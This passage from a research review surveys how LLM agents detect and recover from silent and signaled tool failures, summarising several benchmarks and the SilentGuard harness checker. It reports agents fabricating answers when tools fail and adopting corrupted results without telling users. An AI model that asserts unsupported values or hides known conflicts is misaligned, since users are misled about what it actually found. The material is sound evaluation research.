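The first two discrepancies are fairly harmless because the caller gets an error and can remove the setting. The other two are worse because a caller who trusts the documentation gets no warning. Zhu and Zhang also received "too many requests" errors (HTTP status 429) without the optional header that specifies how long to wait, so these failures were signaled but lacked the information the caller most needed. These were model APIs, not agent tools, and four cases can't show how common such contradictions are, but the cases suggest testing an API's error behavior before relying on it.

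### Warnings that appear or vanish on the way to the model

When a server fails without responding, the harness can still signal the failure to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a timeout for every request. When the timeout expires, the harness should cancel the request and stop waiting, and it can then write an error message for the model. The harness may restart the timeout whenever the server reports progress, but it should still enforce a maximum wait, because a faulty server could report progress forever.

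After any timeout, the server may still have finished the work. The harness should ignore any reply that arrives after it cancels the request, so the model may receive "timed out" when the harness has discarded a correct but late answer.

A harness can also report a failure that did not happen. Some harnesses save time by starting read-only tool calls before the model has finished its reply. If the provider's filter then blocks the reply, the harness may discard the calls in it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a case where the model then receives the message "not run" for a read that did run.

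A harness can also turn a signaled failure into an unsignaled one by dropping the error before it reaches the model. Khurdi documented an example in *No Task Fails Every Time* (August 2026) while measuring how often agents damage data in EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated workplace with customer-service and IT systems. When a tool call failed, the harness received a record that contained an error but no field named `result`. It looked up `result` anyway, found nothing, and gave the model the default value, an empty object (`{}`). For example, if an agent tried to send a notification to its own account, the server returned an explicit HTTP error that this was not allowed, but the model received only `{}`. Tool calls that ran past the 30-second limit also reached the model as `{}`.

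Khurdi then searched the code of the harness and of the measurement software for every place that might catch, retry, replace or drop an error, and found 76 in 22 files. In 41 of them, the software stopped with an error or recorded it in its output files. Another 24 hid the error completely, three hid it from the agent but recorded it, and eight were too trivial to classify. None passed an error to the agent as an error. Many of the 76 had nothing to do with tool calls, so these counts aren't a failure rate, and they cover only one harness and the software around it. The three places that hid errors only from the agent contained identical code, and only one of them was in use, so a single piece of code can be enough to keep a warning from the agent.

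Khurdi counted damaged data by comparing the database before and after each run, so the lost errors did not affect that count. They do affect how to interpret an agent's behavior, because an agent that retries the same notification may look careless to someone who sees the error in the log, although the agent never received it.

Another unsignaled failure affected Khurdi's measurement software. The harness added a limit of 100 rows to any database query that didn't set its own, without notice, so a copy of a larger table would have been incomplete. The software now detects truncation by requesting a very high limit and stopping if the number of rows reaches it.

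A wrapper that passes on only some of an API's fields can have a similar effect, because the fields it drops may include one that carries a warning. Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures by hand and traced 25 to the wrapper and 52 to the API behind it. The most common problem was missing data or fields. They looked where documentation or bug reports already suggested a failure, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such tools fail. Some of the 52 are debatable. For example, the website of KEGG, a biological database, has mapping tools that its API lacks. By the 2004 definition, an API doesn't fail by lacking a feature that its developers never meant it to have.

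Sometimes a warning is passed on without its original cause, which *When Errors Become Narratives* calls dilution. In the system it studied, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which did not identify the upstream problem. The study's rule is that each layer should pass on the original cause. This matters more when the next reader is a language model, because the model may invent an explanation for a vague error.

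### Empty results

An empty result is harder to classify than an error message. Suppose an agent searches two GitHub repositories for a leaked password but has access to only the first. GitHub returns matches from the repositories the caller can access and gives no message about the others. If the first repository doesn't contain the password, the agent gets an empty list, just as it would if neither did. If it had searched the second repository alone, it would have received a 422 error.

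Whether the empty list is a failure depends on what the search is meant to cover. If the API is meant to search only what the caller may read, the list is correct, and GitHub says that its website works the same way. If the agent's search tool is meant to cover both repositories and the second contains the password, the list is an unsignaled content failure. If the second does not contain it either, the list is correct by accident.

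Some published classifications treat empty results as failures. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) counts "Not Found", an empty list or "None" as a tool execution failure if the agent can't recover from it, even when the tool ran successfully. *MCPToolBench++* (2025), a benchmark of agents using MCP tools, lists "Empty Result" among the root causes of failed search calls. This is reasonable for finding out why an agent got stuck, but it counts a correct answer as a tool failure when there was nothing to find.

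An empty list isn't a signal either, unless the tool's interface reserves it for problems. It can still be evidence of a failure, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often the agent should expect a match. Let *m* be the share of queries that have a match, and *f* the share of those for which the tool wrongly returns an empty list. Then the probability that an empty list is wrong is

*fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *m*).

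Suppose *f*, the share of queries with a match for which the tool wrongly returns an empty list, is 2%. If half of all queries have a match, only about 2% of empty lists are wrong. If 99% have a match, as when an agent looks up customers who have just placed an order, about 66% of empty lists are wrong. An empty list can therefore be trusted in the first case but is worth checking in the second, even though the tool is the same.

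Tool developers can remove much of the ambiguity by returning an empty list when the tool searched and found nothing, and an error when it couldn't search. The tool can also report what it searched, which in the password example would reveal that the second repository was missing. GitHub's `incomplete_results` helps a little, since "false" next to an empty list rules out the time limit as the cause.

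The harness has fewer options because it may have no information about why a result is empty. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends always replacing an empty result with "(completed with no output)", since an empty result looks like a failure to the model. This works well for a command that finished normally and printed nothing. In the harness that Khurdi examined, errors and timeouts also arrived as empty objects, so the same replacement would have made failed calls look successful to the model.

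## How agents respond with and without a signal

Losing a warning does little harm if the agent would have detected the failure anyway. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can do this by giving five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with the output of a broken calculator and no warning. The calculator replaced a digit, inserted or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so (2 + 3) × 5 might come out as 21, 205 or −25.

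GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems with its best prompt and no calculator, but only 23% with the broken calculator. GPT-4 fell from 90% to 76%, and Gemini 1.5 from 90% to 84%. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it. Adding the disclaimer "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and a request to verify the output helped the weaker models most. In prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, this addition raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

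The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was now correct half the time. Even without a disclaimer, GPT-4 judged 92% of the outputs correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly. The larger models also rejected most of the wrong results for problems they couldn't solve themselves. So they could often spot an error, but didn't always do so while solving the problem.

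Sun and colleagues also tried two tools from a simulated household robot: an object detector, which might mistake a tomato for an apple, and a planner that proposed the robot's next action. The disclaimer made little difference with these tools. On the planner, GPT-4o's F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, went from 43 to 42 out of 100, and Gemini's went from 49 to 55. This is probably because a model can redo a sum by itself but has more trouble judging from one image whether a pillow is within the robot's reach. The models also rejected many detector outputs whose mistakes didn't matter for the task.

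### What agents notice

An agent in the middle of a long task has more to keep track of than a model checking one sum. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) studied such agents by testing six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. The models were a reasoning variant and an ordinary variant from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families.

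A program between the agent and its tools injected at most one fault per trial. Three of the faults came with an error message:

- a timeout
- a tool that was no longer available
- a renamed parameter, which made the tool reject the call

The fourth was a wrong value without a warning. The program changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list, or replaced a field. Unlike the MCP-Injector experiment, which pooled all its faults, this design can separate signaled failures from unsignaled ones. Kraishan analyzed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, leaving out those in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

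A language model judged whether agents noticed a problem by reading one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without being told whether there had been a fault. By its judgments, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a signaled failure, 58.8% of trials with an unsignaled one and 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The rates for the three signaled faults were between 91.2% and 91.6%, although the faults called for different responses. Timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step of the task, so timing doesn't explain the gap between their rates.

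Because of the false alarms, 58.8% overstates how well agents recognize wrong values. Suppose that an agent is as likely to raise a false alarm over a wrong value as over a correct one. Then the share of wrong values that it really recognizes is

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44.

The same correction gives 88% for signaled failures, so the gap grows from 32.5 to 44 points. The estimate for wrong values is fairly imprecise, since the experiment had only 24 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected rate runs from 46% to 71%.

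The coding adds some uncertainty too. On 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand, the two sets of labels agreed 86% of the time (a kappa of 0.69). Random mistakes at that rate would shrink a real gap, so they can't explain this one. More worryingly, the coding may be biased between the two kinds of failure. An agent that doubts a value but writes nothing about it counts as not noticing, and an error message is harder to pass over without comment than a plausible number. The true gap may be somewhat smaller than the measured one as a result.

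In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates of noticing errors in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They recorded nine real workflows from an e-commerce company, such as recommending products or coaching the host of a live sales stream. At 167 points in these recordings, they prepared three versions of the history: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value, and one with an obvious failure, such as an error message. An agent then took over. Every model so met the same error after the same steps, whereas in most experiments an agent meets a fault only if it calls the faulty tool.

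Depending on the model, agents noticed 21 to 34% of the wrong values and 47 to 59% of the obvious failures. These figures are lower partly because the definition of noticing is stricter. An agent must identify the anomaly and then act on it, for example by calling the tool again. An agent that only reported an error message would count as noticing under Kraishan's definition but not under this one. The labels agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.74), but Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for correct values.

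In one example, a user had read an article about stocks, but the history listed its category as "Pet/Cat". The model GLM-5.2 concluded that the user liked pets. It then looked at the user's videos, found nothing about finance, and took this as confirmation. It recommended canned cat food and cat litter.

### From noticing to recovery

Kraishan counts an agent as *replanning* if its next action differs from the one that failed, and as *recovering* if the environment ends in the same state as in a separate fault-free run of the same model. An agent can notice a failure, replan or recover without doing the other two. For example, it might notice a timeout and repeat the same call, which is not replanning but may well lead to recovery.

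Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for recovery. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate, to 39.9%. The rates after a timeout (59.6%), a renamed parameter (59.2%) and a wrong value (60.4%) were within the ordinary variation between runs. Agents recovered about as often when they noticed the failure (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%).

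That last comparison is misleading because it combines different types of fault. Agents noticed wrong values least often, but wrong values also did little damage to the final state. Within each type of fault, agents were more likely to recover when they noticed the fault (odds ratio 1.51). The odds ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounted for differences between models.

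The experiment's design explains much of the result. Each fault occurred only once, so retrying after a timeout was usually enough. The wrong values changed only the tool's output, not the environment. If a trading account holds $400 and the tool returns $560, the agent may give the user the wrong balance, but the account still holds $400 and the trial can count as recovered. The final state is wrong only if the agent uses the wrong number to change the environment, for instance by ordering $560 worth of shares. The recovery rate of 60.4% is therefore not evidence that the agents' reports were correct.

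Zhang and colleagues judged the final answer instead. Agents solved 72 to 83% of tasks when given the correct value, 51 to 56% after an obvious failure, and 28 to 40% when given the wrong value. These figures are probably too low, because the language model that graded the answers accepted 69 of a sample of 100, while most human annotators accepted 89. But the same model graded all three versions, so the ranking of the three results is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

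These agents could always have recovered, because calling the faulty tool again would not have repeated the error. Few did so, even among those that noticed something. Agents that noticed the error solved 66% of tasks if they called the tool again and 39% if they didn't, though the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how hard their tasks were. One agent called the tool again, received the correct time interval and used it, but later replaced it with its own ten-minute window and so picked the wrong comment from the live stream.

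An agent can also notice a failure and give up too early. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents create issues and reports in GitLab, a platform for software projects. When an agent tried to finish with steps unfinished, it received either advice that listed those steps or a neutral invitation to continue. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8 percentage points. In 20 pairs of runs, the agent with the neutral message succeeded and the agent with the advice failed. All 20 pairs involved a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds. Each failing agent cited the limit, reported that the task was incomplete, and called no more tools. They may have stopped because the advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked.

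### Honest failures and fabricated answers

When an agent doesn't recover, it matters whether the user finds out. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. They graded each final answer as correct, an honest failure (the agent reports that it couldn't get the data, or gives no result) or fabricated (the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported value). Of 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 45.6% were correct, 37.1% were honest failures and 17.3% were fabricated.

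How often agents fabricated answers depended heavily on the kind of fault. When a tool returned truncated or otherwise degraded data as if the call had succeeded, 38.3% of answers were fabricated. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% were fabricated, and 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure. Agents denied permission rarely reached a correct answer, partly because the experiment stopped them from changing the file's permissions. After Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 82% for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 0% to 4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

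"Fabricated" is too harsh a word for some of these answers. In one run, a tool returned half of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. It had correctly added up the rows it received. In the 2004 terminology, the tool's unsignaled content failure led to a content failure by the agent.

In Kaynar and colleagues' study, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated 7% of their answers, compared with 21% for agents that repeated it at most once. When a call returned degraded data, agents rarely repeated it and accepted the data they first received.

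Adding a second model to monitor the agents and code to check their answers against the tool outputs lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. These safeguards helped less with degraded data (38.3% to 32.1%), because the step-by-step supervision began only after an error appeared. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with degraded data.

### Where the experiments agree

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured another outcome, whether the agent takes a suitable recovery step. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and varies both the signal and the persistence of each failure. The agent should retry after a transient failure and, after a permanent one, switch to another tool or stop if there is none. The table compares the main results.

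| Study | Outcome | With a signal | Without a signal | No failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kraishan | Agent treats the result as a problem | 91% | 59% | 27% |
| Kraishan | Environment ends in the expected state | 40–60% | 60% | 63% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent identifies the anomaly and acts on it | 47–59% | 21–34% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Final answer solves the task | 51–56% | 28–40% | 72–83% |
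| Zhu and colleagues, transient | Agent takes a suitable recovery step | 81% | 28% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, permanent | Agent takes a suitable recovery step | 38% | 18% | – |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent fabricates an answer | 16% | 35% | – |

The rows use different tasks and definitions, so results are comparable only within a row. Agents did worse without a signal in every row except the one for the final state of the environment, which usually shows no sign of a wrong value. The gap in ToolMaze is smaller for permanent failures because agents often failed to recover from those even with an error message.

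The ToolMaze figures are averages over nine models, which were given a prompt that warned of failures. The figures may be slightly too low because of a fault in ToolMaze's own harness, which *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept them all in the history, where the skipped calls looked to the model as if they had run.

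### Does the signal cause the difference?

An error message usually warns the agent and also replaces a value that the agent might otherwise have used. The obvious failures that Zhang and colleagues prepared likewise removed the wrong value, so their comparison can't separate the two effects. It therefore can't confirm the obvious explanation, that agents respond to error messages and not to content.

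Kaynar and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of misleading content from that of a missing warning. In a further experiment with 27 tasks, they kept the fault at the same tool and the same point, and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated 35.2% of answers after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after an explicit denial. Neither the partial data nor the empty result carried a warning, yet their rates differ by about 15 points. The empty result and the denial differ by about 4 points, which could be chance with some 324 runs per condition. So most of the 19-point difference between partial data and denial seems to come from the misleading content, and little from the missing warning.

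An empty result can itself be a clue, though, when the agent has good reason to expect data. The experiment also doesn't show how agents would respond if the misleading data came with a warning, the case tool developers would most like to know about.

Detection also depends on how conspicuous the error is. In the e-commerce workflows, agents noticed 34% of numbers shifted into a neighboring range, but only 10% of categories made too broad or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only when compared with the rest of the user's profile. They excluded outdated values from the experiment because the agent could not have identified them from the history. Some of the values that Kraishan corrupted were easier to catch, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. This may be a second reason that agents noticed errors at a higher rate in that experiment.

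Yet making an unsignaled error obvious doesn't ensure that agents respond well to it. For ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues told a language model to write the unsignaled errors so that they would be "OBVIOUS when read by a human or AI". The errors included negative prices, percentages above 100, and the weather in Tokyo for a question about Beijing. Agents still took a suitable step after only 28% of the transient ones. Without an error message, an agent can catch a negative price only by comparing the result with what it knows about prices.

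### Prompts and reasoning

If agents can spot errors but often don't look for them, telling them to look might help. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it had expected. Over 480 trials with the two Claude Haiku variants, the rate at which agents noticed errors rose by 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, but neither increase was statistically significant. For wrong values, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

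Longer instructions have worked better in some settings. ToolMaze tested a prompt with a warning that tools might fail, signs to look for in the data, and instructions on when to stop. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate after unsignaled transient failures rose from 7% to 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 6% to 28%. MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve. The prompt was more specific than Kraishan's single line, but the errors in ToolMaze were also more conspicuous, so it is unclear which difference explains the better results.

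Some instructions changed the agents' behavior more than their results. Zhang and colleagues had three models reflect on whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. GLM-5.2 then returned to the source of the wrong value more than three times as often, but the models' success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value they hadn't obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with degraded data it rose from 38% to 40%. Such an instruction can't help an agent that treats incomplete data as complete.

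The evidence on whether reasoning helps seems contradictory. Kraishan compared reasoning variants with ordinary variants from the same model family, using 450 matched pairs of trials with a fault. The reasoning variants noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often, but recovered about as often. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

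One comparison is between two trained variants of a model, and the other is between the same model with and without a written step. The outcomes, noticing less and fabricating more, also differ. The coding may have missed any doubts that the reasoning variants expressed only in their thinking phase. The result for the variants comes from three pairs of models and is clear only for Qwen3, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. The Claude difference disappeared in one of two analyses, and the DeepSeek difference was not significant.

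### Newer models

Kraishan tested models from 2025 or earlier, and even the newest models in the e-commerce experiment are no longer the latest. More capable models have done somewhat better so far. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 34% of the wrong values and kept 53% of its normal success rate, while GLM-5.2 noticed 22% and kept 35%. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery.

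Gupta tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In one experiment, it and a Claude model completed every recoverable case that had a result. GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 72 of 96 runs, though some of those 96 were cases no agent could complete. This is decent evidence that newer models cope well with failures such as rate limits and lost requests. However, the harness handled part of the recovery automatically, the prompt supplied the exact text to write, and most of the faults came with an error message. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-6.1 Sol would notice a plausible wrong value.

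## When a checker adds the missing warning

A harness can report when a server's reply is wrong, as well as when the server stops responding. Suppose a server returns a wrong count without a warning, and a checker in the harness flags the mistake. Avižienis and colleagues treat each component of a system as a system itself, so the failure is unsignaled for the server alone but signaled for the server and checker together.

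Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi built such a checker, SilentGuard, and describe it in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. SilentGuard tests a result by sending more queries to the same API, and it can remove a value before the model reads it. Their experiments also cover a case missing from the studies of agents' responses, in which the agent receives a misleading value with a warning.

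### Misnamed filters in public APIs

Dip and colleagues first tested how 15 public research APIs handle plausible mistakes. They sent each API an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered one, and two or three with a wrong filter name. For example, the gene database of NCBI, a US center for biotechnology data, expects `human[orgn]` inside the search term, but a caller might send `organism=human` instead.

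Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, or 691 times the correct count. The smallest error came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife observations, which returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. Three APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and six of the 14 that Dip and colleagues could test returned fewer records per page than requested, with no error. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently on at least one kind of mistake.

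The survey doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes. It is also debatable whether the APIs failed. Some APIs ignore unknown parameters by design, a policy called lenient handling. If that was the intent here, the fault is in the request, though the agent still gets a wrong count.

A second survey shows that a checker's ability to catch errors depends on which rules its schema contains. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent malformed requests to commercial APIs from 27 vendors through an intermediary that validates each request against a schema. They excluded requests that the servers understood anyway. All 111 requests that violated a rule in the schema produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that violated a rule found only in the written description failed without a signal.

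The intermediary raised 110 of the 111 errors itself, and those requests never reached a vendor. The result is therefore good evidence that a validator can supply missing warnings, but it says little about the vendors' own error handling. The validator's messages were also more useful. They named the bad parameter and listed its legal values, while the 14 rejections by vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". (Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company that runs the intermediary.)

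### The count identity

A schema can't reveal that a server has ignored a valid filter. For that, SilentGuard uses a fact about counting. Let *N*(*A*) be the number of records that meet condition *A*. Every record that meets *A* either meets a second condition *B* or doesn't, so

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*).

Suppose a catalog holds ten tissue samples. Six passed quality control, and two of those six are tumor samples. An agent asks how many samples passed and are tumors, and the harness sends the other two queries itself:

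| Query | Correct API | API that ignores the tumor filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed and tumor | 2 | 6 |
| Passed and not tumor | 4 | 6 |
| Passed | 6 | 6 |
| Identity | 2 + 4 = 6, holds | 6 + 6 ≠ 6, fails |

An API that ignores the filter only in the first query also fails the check, since 6 + 4 isn't 6. It would satisfy the identity only if every passing sample were in the tumor group, and then 6 would be the right answer.

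SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition because testing only one can miss an error. Suppose the API ignores the quality filter instead, and the catalog has three tumor samples in total. The three queries then return 3, 7 and 10, which satisfy the identity although the first count should be 2. Testing the quality condition reveals the error, because the counts for "passed and tumor", "not passed and tumor" and "tumor" are all 3, and 3 + 3 isn't 3. A query with *k* conditions needs up to 2*k* extra queries.

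Inspecting the first reply could not have revealed either fault. It contains only the number 6 and a success status, and a correct API would send the same reply if its catalog held six passing tumor samples. Any checker that uses only the reply must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. An agent with some idea of the true number might get suspicious, but that knowledge comes from outside the reply.

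Li and colleagues found an example in a people-search API. A query for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the range was written "51,200", the vendor's format. When the range was written "51-200", the query returned 160,884 people, which looks reasonable until someone runs it with no range and gets the same number.

The idea behind the identity comes from database testing. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021) summarizes work by Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su, who split queries into parts, compared the combined results with the original result, and found 175 bugs in widely used database systems. The same comparison works for lists. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) calls it "complete partitions", meaning that the partial results together should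 contain the same items as the whole. SilentGuard's contribution is to run such a test while the agent works, on each filtered count it receives.

### Warning the agent or withholding the value

When a count fails the test, SilentGuard repeats the call once, in case the fault was temporary. If the new result fails too, the harness removes the count and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined. It then accepts only counts that have passed the test. After rejecting two other answers, the harness itself answers "cannot be determined".

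Dip and colleagues compared this with milder responses on seven open-weight models. Each of 36 tasks asked how many of 400 invented records met two or three conditions. The API returned only a count, so agents couldn't check the records themselves. Each of the six faults recurred on every call. The table shows averages across the models, with the lowest and highest models' results in brackets.

| Harness response | Wrong count | Correct count | No count | Correct on fault-free tasks |
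| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.0% (32–87%) | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% (19–87%) | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and the prompt allows abstaining | 18.2% (0–59%) | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Value withheld (SilentGuard) | 1.7% (0–4%) | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone made little difference. A prompt that urged caution and allowed agents to abstain did no better alone (73.3% wrong). Combining the two cut wrong answers to 18.2%, though one model still gave a wrong count in 59% of runs.

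The evidence behind a warning also mattered. The harness blocked counts that another language model judged unreliable. This left 70.8% of answers wrong when the model judged the counts without the extra queries, and 6.1% when it had the query results.

SilentGuard differs from the third row of the table by removing the number and also by controlling the final answer. A variant that controlled the answer but left the failed count visible gave 8.8% wrong answers. In about half of these, the agent had tried other queries until one passed the test, then reported that query's count. Removing the number seems to help, but the low figure of 1.7% depends heavily on the harness's control over the answer, so it doesn't measure the models' judgment.

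Withholding the count brings the API and harness together closer to what the 2004 vocabulary calls fail-controlled. They still fail to deliver the count, but when the test can detect the fault, they nearly always fail in one known way, with a warning.

Three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models gave similar results. Wrong answers fell from 70.2% without a guard to 0.5% with SilentGuard, and accuracy on fault-free tasks rose from 92.1% to 98.1%. The effect of a plain warning varied widely by model. Wrong answers fell from 89% to 11% for Sol but only from 62% to 54% for Terra, and they rose from 59% to 63% for Luna. The setting with warnings also lowered the three models' accuracy on fault-free tasks to 71.8%, and the published results don't explain why.

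Telling the GPT-5.6 models to run the identity test themselves also worked badly. They gave a wrong count in 4.5% of faulty runs but a correct count on only 20.4% of fault-free tasks, probably because they mostly refused to answer. Dip and colleagues ran these models on a company platform and can't release the logs, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

### Warnings that agents read and disregard

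The agents noticed many of the warnings. Their average stated confidence was 1.00 on fault-free tasks and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers that followed a warning mentioned it. Those mentions at least give the user a hint, so the 70.1% error rate somewhat overstates the harm. But most answers still contained the wrong number despite the warning.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that agents also noticed problems without acting on them when no harness added a warning. They corrupted the results of web searches, code execution and a second language model that summarized documents. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of runs and the correct value in 64 to 73%. Across 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted corrupted search or code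 results included a warning to the user.

The Qwen figures come from full reasoning traces. For two GPT models, Yang and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning, which mentioned conflicts in the code results in 4 to 14% of such runs. The GPT models may have detected fewer conflicts, or the summaries may have omitted some that appeared in the full reasoning.

An explicit label helped only slightly. Yang and colleagues marked corrupted search results as having "Low" reliability and told six models to consider the label. The models adopted the false content 70.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% without the label and instruction.

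However, warnings can raise task completion when they list alternative tools. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached a warning to suspicious tool results in ToolMaze, listed other tools that could do the same step, and left the agent free to ignore the warning. Four models completed 28.1% of tasks with these warnings and 10.9% without them. In a follow-up with two models, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points.

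This suggests that agents disregard a warning partly because it leaves them with no obvious next step. Permission to abstain gives them one, and so does a list of other tools. In the experiments with SilentGuard's counts, a warning that also named recovery tools reduced wrong answers to 37.2%, but agents didn't get more counts right. They mostly said they couldn't determine the count.

### When withholding is worth it

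SilentGuard also avoids wrong answers mainly by abstaining. Under faults, the share of correct counts fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the lost counts were originally correct, because one of the six faults affected only negated conditions. Under that fault, the agent's original query could return the correct number while the harness's extra query failed, so the warning was a false alarm for that reply.

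Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the harm a wrong count does. If a correct count is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *c*, withholding is better during faults when

2.4 − 1.7*c* > 16.4 − 74.0*c*,

that is, when *c* exceeds about 0.19. For most uses a wrong count surely does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Faults are also only part of the picture. If a quarter of tasks encounter one, SilentGuard answers 67% of all tasks, with 3.3% of its answers wrong. Without it, agents answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong.

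The harness could instead try to calculate the right count another way. This recovered 57.3% of counts under the faults that Dip and colleagues had designed it for. Under six new kinds of fault, 49 of its repaired counts were wrong. The harness had marked all 49 as verified, so a user would have more reason to believe them than the original errors.

Agents recover more easily when the checker can show them what went wrong. Dip and colleagues tested agents on nine real APIs, using documentation that misnamed one filter. With SilentGuard, the share of runs in which the open-weight models reported a wrong count fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and the share with a correct count rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from comparing each request with the API's published list of parameters. The harness rejected the wrong name and listed the allowed ones, so the agent could often correct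 its query.

That comparison did not help when the documentation gave the right name but the wrong date format, and every answer was wrong. SilentGuard's other test, which changes a filter's value and checks that the count changes, reduced wrong answers to 20.0%. Only 2.9% of answers were correct, because the agents knew that the filter had no effect but not why.

SilentGuard needs no additional language model, but its queries take time. The guard increased the average duration of a run with a fault from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and almost tripled token use.

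### Brief faults, false alarms and blind spots

For brief faults, sending every call twice and using the second reply worked better than SilentGuard. In ToolMaze, this blind retry completed 60.4% of tasks when a fault affected only the first call, while SilentGuard completed 47.6%. SilentGuard repeats a call only if a check fails, whereas a blind retry can clear an undetected fault. But a blind retry can't clear a permanent fault, and it left 74.4% of answers wrong on the counting tasks. In ToolMaze, it also repeated bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

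ToolMaze has no count identity to test, so SilentGuard relies there on *learned checks*, regularities in earlier correct results. For instance, if a price was positive in all *n* earlier examples, a negative price triggers the check. SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2) and withholds a value only if this is at most 1%, which takes at least 98 examples. No learned check in the experiment had more than 52, so SilentGuard only issued warnings. Even so, its success rate on fault-free tasks was 4.6 points below that of Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor.

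Learned checks also miss many faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested theirs on faults modeled on real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the checks. The checks detected about 46% of these faults. With one of the models, they caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text.

The count identity can raise false alarms too. If one of the six passing samples has no recorded tissue type, a database may count it as neither tumor nor non-tumor. The three queries then return 2, 3 and 6, and the identity fails although the agent's count of 2 is correct. Database testers avoid this by adding a third category for missing values, as *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) describes, but SilentGuard doesn't. The identity can also fail if totals are estimated or change between queries. It held on all 25 live queries that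 Dip and colleagues tried, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

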